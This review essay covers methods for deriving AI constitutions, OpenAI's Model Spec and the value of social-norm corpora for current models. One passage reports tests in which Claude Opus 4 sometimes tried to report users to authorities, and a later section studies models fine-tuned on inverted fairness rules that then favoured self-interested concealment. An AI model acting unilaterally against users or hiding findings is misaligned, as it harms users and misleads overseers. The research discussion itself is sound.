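Researchers can also start with verdicts on cases and look for principles that explain them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, inverse constitutional AI. A language model reads some examples from a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies, and proposes principles that might explain their choices. A model then applies each principle to other pairs, and the researchers keep a set of principles that together predict people's choices well.

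A principle's coverage is the share of pairs it applies to, and its accuracy is how often it matches people's preferred reply among those pairs. Clifford and colleagues found that many of the proposed principles were too narrow to apply to more than a handful of pairs. Broader ones tended to be vague. Human annotators have the same difficulty when they write rules of thumb, so machine authorship isn't the only cause.

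Their refined method drops principles with very low coverage or accuracy and rewrites the mediocre ones, meaning those with an accuracy between 55% and 65% for most of the models they tested. The model that rewrites a principle receives examples where the principle succeeded and where it failed. For example, "Prefer the reply that discourages noise at night" might fail when someone asks whether to set off an alarm because of a fire. The model could add an exception for emergencies or replace "noise" with "unnecessary noise". They instruct the model to make the principle more general and less ambiguous, so adding an exception is only one possible repair.

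A list of principles doesn't determine a decision, because someone or something still has to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. In the other, each applicable principle cast a vote and the majority won. The results are averages over three datasets and six models:

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
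|---|---|---|
| Model and majority vote choose the same reply | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Model matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |

Guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time, so the principles explain only part of what people preferred. Refinement helped the majority vote more than it helped the model, probably because the model's own judgments were already compensating for badly written principles. When a model performs well under a short constitution, much of that performance may therefore come from the model rather than the constitution.

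Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same answer on repeated runs about 81% of the time. Refinement hardly changed the agreement between models, though it slightly reduced their agreement on whether a principle applied. This was mostly because of the weakest model, which may have handled the more complex wording less well.

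A more basic problem is that several principles can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English. The other, longer reply says it doesn't understand the two words and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the longer reply, so a model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator chose it because the first reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

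Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from people's written reasons. They also collect general statements about how AI should behave, because people reacting to particular replies rarely mention problems that current chatbots already avoid. The Reddit posts behind Social Chemistry 101 have a similar gap. Survey participants clearly preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by inverse constitutional AI, but models trained on the two constitutions had similar benchmark scores.

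### One principle, several readings

He and colleagues measured how much disagreement a single principle can cause. They adapted 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in over 85%. One of the two requires a reply to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is close to the general principle that Kundu and colleagues tested.

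Requiring all five models to agree is a strict test. If each model departed from the usual answer at random 13% of the time, the five would disagree in about half of the conversations. For them to disagree in 85% of conversations, each would have to depart from the usual answer about 32% of the time. So the principles just above the halfway mark may be reasonably clear, but the worst two are not.

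The way the researchers adapted the principles probably increased the disagreement. Under the original principles, a judge chooses the response that most supports, say, equality. Under the adapted versions, a response must support equality, which leaves a judge with no obvious answer if the response is a soup recipe. Some models may have passed it because nothing in it opposes equality, and others may have failed it because nothing in it supports equality. In actual training, the judge would only have to compare two recipes.

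The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. First, they told the models how to interpret a principle, for example narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. On the five most disputed principles, models with no such instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most. Second, they reworded the principle. To measure the effect of rewording, they had one model judge each reply under 12 methods of interpretation and calculated the entropy of its verdicts, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of verdicts for each answer. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly.

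Rewording brought the entropy close to zero, but partly by making the principles easier to satisfy. One principle originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. When this was changed to not "promote or condone" them, its average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe clearly meets the new version but arguably fails the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a reply that describes torture neutrally could also meet only the new version.

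A principle can also become more consistent without becoming more specific. "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", and its entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016. The new version is no clearer about what the risks are. Entropy would be zero for any principle that every reply passes or every reply fails, so a team should also check whether people agree with the verdicts.

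### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, a document OpenAI publishes to describe how it wants its models to behave, combines several levels of generality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the structure. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply whatever a user or developer wants. A larger set of defaults applies until someone asks for something different. Examples show how to handle difficult cases. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the right response is to write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

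The March article also makes a good case for writing detailed rules. Greater intelligence doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another, so a rule like "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to decide which content to refuse and give people outside the company no text to dispute. Detailed rules also reduce variation in responses to similar requests and give evaluators something to test. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously, which is nearly the opposite of what Kundu and colleagues tried.

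According to the article, though, some rules become unnecessary. An older rule required models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learned to do this without the rule. OpenAI also expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills that rules can't fully capture, such as communicating uncertainty well.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update drops most of the rules about style.

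The update moves only partly from rules to principles. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries and the system for deciding whose instructions take priority, but added guidance on using context and a default of following relevant social norms. Like the principle about consideration in the blender table, that default covers a huge number of everyday norms for a model that already knows them.

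Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This matters more in a document that relies on judgment, because examples are one of the few ways to show good judgment. It is too early to measure the effect of the change. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

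### Choosing between rules and principles

The best argument for general principles is that nobody can foresee every case. In 2023, the organisers of the public constitution removed the proposal that "The AI should report illegal activity", because a chatbot could not report anything. Two years later, He and colleagues cited tests in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it treated as seriously immoral. A list of specific rules written in 2023 would probably not have covered this.

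The same episode also supports detailed rules. Anthropic had not explicitly told the model to report anyone. He and colleagues suggest that a vague principle about reducing risks to humanity could lead to such behaviour, though they admit the cause is hard to establish. A general principle gave the model some guidance in a new situation, but its effect was hard to predict. Once developers know about the situation, they can write a specific rule for it, and people can argue about whether that rule is right.

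Of these studies, only the one by Kundu and colleagues directly compares specific and general principles using the same training questions and answers. Specific principles did slightly better on known problems, and the study suggests that general ones can extend to problems nobody listed. But it used a 2023 model and mostly measured what chatbots say about themselves, so it is weak evidence about everyday manners. The other experiments mainly compare principles by who wrote them or measure how consistently models apply them.

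A more useful test would be to write the same everyday norms at each level of the scale and have models apply them to ordinary cases, exceptions and unfamiliar customs. Researchers could then compare the verdicts with each other and with those of people who live by the norms. If a model did as well with "be considerate" as with a rule about Sunday drilling, the rule would be unnecessary for that model.

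Courts already combine the two approaches. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes a judge who starts with written rules, looks at how earlier courts applied them, and relies more on values when a case differs from the precedents. A chatbot's developers could similarly write a general principle, attach examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and add a specific rule where the examples don't settle the matter. Specific rules are most needed for conventions that don't follow from the principle, conflicts on which reasonable people disagree, and situations where users have to know the answer in advance. The blender at 5am is probably none of these, since a capable model that aims to be considerate should be able to work it out.

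## Whether the corpora are still useful with current models

If a capable model can infer that running a blender at 5am is inconsiderate, there seems to be little point in storing the rule. The best evidence that models can infer such norms comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview and a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

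Two years later, the researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. They then calculated how far each model's estimates, and each participant's own ratings, were from the real averages:

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with whole-number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
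| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers.

However, the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own view. Someone who thinks kissing at the movies is perfectly fine would answer 9 and be 4.4 points off the average, even if they knew that most people are less relaxed about it. By the paper's figures, the average for a typical scenario has a standard error of 0.32 and rests on about 40 ratings, so individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a participant who knew every average but answered with their own opinion would be off by about 1.6 points, nearly twice the error of the worst model.

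Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard, which is only partly true. The same team's follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), tested the point by asking 320 people to estimate the averages, as the models did. Six models still clearly beat the average person, partly because many people gave extreme answers even when estimating what a whole population thinks. This is a weaker result than beating everybody, but it removes the main objection.

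### Errors that models share

The models in the first study also tended to make the same mistakes. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies (the human average was 4.57, and the models' estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53). Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels make kissing in the cinema seem more welcome than other moviegoers find it. The models also underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble at the movies. Mumbling usually sounds like a fault, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. People rated it 4.00, but all four models rated it 2 or lower.

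Three of the four models also rated reading in church far too low. People probably had hymns and prayers in mind, while the models may have treated it as reading a novel. The mistake reflects the wording as much as the models, because "reading in church" doesn't specify what is being read.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. This limits what a team can gain by consulting several models. If k models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). For four models and ρ = 0.49, this factor is 0.79, and an unlimited number of similar models could not bring it below 0.70. If people's errors were independent, averaging 20 people would multiply the error by √(1/20), or 0.22.

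The follow-up found that averaging several models helped little, averaging people's much worse estimates helped greatly, and combining people and models worked best. Human judgments are therefore still worth having for norms that models know well, because they can correct mistakes that another model would repeat.

There is also more to a norm than its average rating. Rai and colleagues found that their models predicted too much gossip and confrontation after a breach, and were also wrong about the emotions involved. The models tied guilt too closely to shame and treated anger, contempt and disgust as more alike than people do. A model could therefore predict accurately how rude people think it is to run the blender and still be wrong about how the neighbours will feel.

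### Differences among 90 societies

Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. The models had to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

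An estimate of cultural differences can be wrong in two ways. Suppose three societies rate singing on a bus at −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has the right pattern but makes the differences too small. A model that estimates 1, 0 and −1 has the right size and the wrong pattern. The researchers measured size by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, and pattern by the correlation between the two. The last two columns show how well the models did within each society:

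| Model | Size of differences (1 is correct) | Pattern of differences | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The models understated the differences between societies by more than half and were often poor at predicting which societies were stricter. A model could get a high correlation within Japan by reusing a generic list, because people everywhere think it is better to talk at a party than to shout at a funeral. The last column has the same limitation as the American study, since respondents gave their own views, but here the comparison favored the models much less. Each model had at least one society where it beat no more than 17% of respondents.

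Accuracy varied greatly by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation with the pattern averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviours that respondents considered vulgar, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in kissing than in talking, and models are least likely to learn norms that people find too dull to write about.

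Prompting in the local language helped somewhat, raising the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removing 22% to 69% of the shortfall in size. But some of the extra variation did not match the variation in people's answers. No model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, whether it was prompted in English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey said. A chatbot with no information about its user may therefore apply an imprecise estimate of American manners.

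One weakness of the survey is its use of convenience samples, in which an average of 70% of people were students. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the averages for students alone were almost identical, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation. Survey noise is not a large factor either, since correcting for it raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. A bigger limitation is that newer models have since come out, and two of the four tested ran without reasoning before they answered. Still, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, so there is no sign here that the problem was already going away. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a similar problem with moral values, which models overestimated for Western nations and underestimated for others.

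These results are a good argument for collecting norms around the world, but they give little reason to use the old corpora. Those mostly record American judgments, and models need the least improvement on American norms. American rules about talking on a bus can't show how Algerians and Saudis differ. Even NormBank's entries about other countries were written in the United States, so they could reflect the same outsider's view as the models' answers.

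New data would also need to have everyone rate the same scenarios. The survey of 90 societies worked because it did this, whereas a corpus of freely written rules gives each country a different list. The new data should also keep individual answers, because Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, find enough disagreement within countries to argue against giving each country a single label.

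A team might not have to ask every question in every society. *Same flavours, different taste buds* describes a model that predicts norms from how much concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is and how sensitive a society is to that type. The model accounts for 88% of the variance in the 90-society ratings. However, much of that variance is between scenarios, which societies broadly agree on, so the figure may have the same flaw as the models' high correlations within societies. A better test would be how well the model predicts which societies are stricter about a given behaviour.

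### Teaching small models and writing tests

These corpora were originally built to teach models norms, and that need has shrunk. A model with 9 billion parameters can already write useful norms after seeing three examples. Further training on a corpus can even make a model worse. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning LLaMA-3.2-11B on rules about fairness from Social Chemistry 101, then testing it on 1,819 other cases from the same corpus, where the training should have helped most. The share of responses that were both correct (they agreed with the reference norm) and coherent (the action matched the stated rule) fell from 90.3% before training to 67.4% afterwards.

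Much of that drop is in coherence, which is the less reliable measure because the two models that judged the responses often disagreed about it. The score for correctness alone still fell, from 91.5% to 83.1%. Perhaps the model learned to imitate the form of the training examples and lost some of what it had learned before.

Small models can still learn a format or a fixed set of labels by training on these corpora. Developers have used ProsocialDialog in this way to build inexpensive safety filters. A team could instead have a large model label the training messages, but the small model would learn the large model's mistakes. Human labels avoid this problem, provided that the team wants the small model to apply the annotators' standards.

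The corpora are more useful as a source of test cases, because hundreds of believable situations are hard to invent, and most of those in Social Chemistry 101 began as something a real person wrote. The old labels are less reusable, since new raters recruited by Rai and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them.

Most situations are also too short for a demanding test. *Follow the Norm* used GPT-5 mini to expand descriptions averaging 11 words into scenarios of about 250 words. This adds realism, but any added fact could change the verdict. If the longer story mentions that the flatmates were already up, the blender is no longer rude and the original label is wrong. People therefore need to judge the expanded version. *Where Norms and References Collide* followed a workable order for its robot benchmark, testing the original scenes on people first and generating variations afterwards.

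### Auditing what training data instils

Because its rules have labels, Social Chemistry 101 also lets researchers train a model on a known set of norms and see what changes, which was the main aim of *Follow the Norm*. The researchers took rules about fairness that annotators expected more than 75% of people to accept, and used GPT-5 mini to write an opposite for each. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B, once on the original rules and once on the inverted ones, using LoRA, which leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

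Each version then faced 100 dilemmas in which it played an assistant or an administrator that had discovered a secret. In one, an auditor finds that executives interfered in a decision and must either say so or report that the investigation found nothing. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so that it encouraged honesty and fairness, encouraged the opposite, or took no side. Two people sorted a sample of the models' reasons without knowing which version had written each one.

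Without a steering prompt, the LLaMA trained on inverted rules gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, 85% of the time. The original LLaMA mostly cited rules or moral principles. Pixtral also shifted, to about 65% self-interested reasons, though many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen shifted less, and about 70% of its reasons remained moral.

Prompts affected the models' reasons at least as much as training did. With the prompt for honesty and fairness, all the sampled reasons from every version of LLaMA appealed to moral principles, even those from the version trained on inverted rules. With the opposite prompt, 85% of the original LLaMA's reasons were self-interested although it had not been trained on inverted rules, so an audit of the training data alone would miss this behavior.

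The sample had only 180 responses per model, 20 for each of nine combinations of training and prompt, so 85% means 17 responses. All 100 dilemmas are variations on two stories, and all the training rules concern fairness. The paper is also inconsistent about concealment, which it introduces as the safe option because it protects privacy, but counts as misaligned in the results. The models' reasons are therefore more informative than their choices.

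A more serious problem is that GPT-5 mini wrote the inverted rules. The norm-breaking scenarios were more than twice as long as the others and used almost four times as many different words, so the models may have learned a style as well as the norms. The researchers report that words common in the training data were also common in the answers, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90, but they acknowledge that this can't separate the effect of style from that of norms. The damage came from deliberately inverted rules, and LLaMA's reasons after training on the real rules resembled the original model's, so the experiment doesn't show that Reddit's norms corrupt a model.

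The method would reveal more if it compared sets of real rules with each other. Researchers could train one copy of a model on rules about loyalty and another on rules about fairness, matched for length and wording, and give both the same dilemmas. They could also compare rules written by different groups of annotators. Few other datasets have the labels needed for these comparisons.

### Whether a match with people shows knowledge or style

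Human-written norms can also serve as a standard for judging models' advice, but a Danish study shows how this can go wrong. For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a radio programme that has run since 2003. Listeners write in about neighbours, partners and colleagues, and a panel, usually of three guests, discusses what the listener should do. The researchers gave models the dilemmas as ordinary requests for advice. One language model then split every answer into separate suggestions, and another checked which matched the panel's.

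They calculated two scores. Let A be the number of matched suggestions on which the model and the panel agree, and C the number on which one recommends what the other advises against. The first score divides A by the total number of suggestions from both sides. The second is A/(A + C), which ignores suggestions that only one side made. The final result is the average of the two:

| Model | Average score |
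|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large, from a Danish company | 0.484 |

Mistral Small's better result may come from its style, since it would be surprising if a small French model understood Danish manners better than GPT-5 and a model from Denmark. In the researchers' comparison, it gave shorter, vaguer advice ("you could consider"), while the larger Mistral model produced long lists of detailed instructions, unlike guests chatting on the radio.

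The first score favours shorter lists of suggestions. Suppose the panel makes 8 suggestions. A model that makes 6, of which 4 match, scores 4/14, or 0.29. A model that makes 20, of which 6 match, scores 6/28, or 0.21, although it found more of the panel's advice. Its other 14 suggestions may be acceptable to Danes, but they lower its score because nobody on the programme mentioned them. (If each suggestion has one match, two identical lists score only 0.5, so the highest possible average would be 0.75.) Vague suggestions also tend to score higher, because "talk to your neighbour" matches more advice than "invite your neighbour for coffee on Thursday and bring up the drilling".

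The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well each model represents Danish norms. Kostiuk and colleagues did not check whether their scores track people's judgments of the advice, and the model that did the matching, Gemma 3, was also one of the models ranked. Asking every model for the same number of suggestions, and having Danes mark the unmatched ones as acceptable or not, would help separate knowledge of the norms from style. A second panel discussing the same dilemmas would show how closely one group of Danes' advice matches another's.

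The same problem is worse in Social Chemistry 101 because its rules are so short. A model that adds a sensible exception will match the human rule less closely than one that leaves it out. The programme, though, is an excellent source of fresh material. People really had the problems it discusses, and the discussions exist mostly as audio, so models are less likely to have read the answers.

### Items seen in training and norms that age

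That advantage matters because the older corpora have been online for years, and a model trained on a test item may reproduce a memorized verdict rather than reason its way to one. K2's developers list all of ProsocialDialog in its training data, but usually nobody outside the company knows whether a model has seen a corpus. In *Follow the Norm*, Qwen and LLaMA each answered at least 90% of the Social Chemistry cases correctly before any fine-tuning, while Pixtral answered 39% correctly. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen different amounts of the corpus in training, though Pixtral's incoherent answers are a simpler explanation.

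Changing a fact in an item so that the right answer changes is a better test for memorisation than rewording the item, because a reworded item is harder to recognise but can still be answered correctly from memory. For example, if a model still labels running a blender at 5am as rude when everyone in the building is up and waiting for breakfast, it is probably repeating a judgement from its training data.

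Ageing seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), the paper that introduced the 90-society survey, compares its ratings with those from a survey about 20 years earlier. On a six-point scale, these were the average changes for some of the behaviours across 22 societies:

| Behaviour | Change in acceptability | Societies where it became more acceptable |
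|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45.5% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Even crying, which changed most, moved by little more than half a point in two decades. At that rate, it would have moved by less than 0.2 points since the workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101. Norms don't always change steadily, as the pandemic showed with handshakes, and an average over ten situations can hide a large change in one. New technology can also speed up change, which is probably why headphones are near the top of the table. But most rules about arguing or eating on a bus should still be usable.

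An old corpus also records the norms of its time, which current models are poor at reconstructing. Eriksson and colleagues had the four models estimate ratings for 2003 as well as the present. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change for 56% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%, but GPT-5 (52%), Claude Opus 4.6 (50%) and GPT-5.4 (46%) did worse. Some of the measured change may reflect differences between the two surveys, but a historian of manners would still be better off using what people wrote at the time than a model's estimates.

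Another advantage of Social Chemistry 101 is that its workers finished in 2020, before they could have asked a chatbot to write their rules, so their sentences are independent of current models' habits. A new project would struggle to reproduce this. The later corpora ProsocialDialog and NormBank were written partly with GPT-3. However, this independence doesn't make up for Social Chemistry 101's narrow pool of workers.

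### When to reuse, collect or prompt

Which option makes sense depends on what a team needs to know and whose norms it concerns:

| Need | Choice | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Typical American views of ordinary behaviour | Prompt a model | Check a sample against people, since several models may share an error |
| Rules for a new everyday situation | Prompt a model, with a few examples from a corpus | Have people who know the setting review them |
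| A cheap filter with fixed labels | Reuse a corpus for fine-tuning | Compare it with the same model before training |
| Realistic test cases | Reuse the situations | Change the facts and collect new verdicts |
| Effects of particular norms in training data | Reuse a labelled subset | Match the style of the sets being compared |
| What Americans wrote before chatbots were common | Reuse Social Chemistry 101 | Describe who wrote the rules |
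| Differences between societies | Collect anew | Ask the same questions everywhere and keep individual answers |
| How many people accept a norm | Collect anew | Ask for their own view separately from their guess about others |
| Norms about new technology or a recent upheaval | Collect anew | Record the date and repeat the survey later |

A team that can't decide between prompting a model and collecting human judgments can run a pilot. It could pick 100 cases from its own application, have a model estimate how acceptable people find each one, and ask 80 people to rate 50 cases each, which gives 40 ratings per case. If opinions vary as much as they did in the American study, each average will have a standard error of about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, which is precise enough to reveal errors as large as the models' typical 0.7 to 0.9. If the model's estimates are close to people's average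 ratings in nearly every case, the team can use the model and save the money. If the large errors are concentrated in a few kinds of case, such as religious services or shared kitchens, the team can pay people to judge just those kinds.
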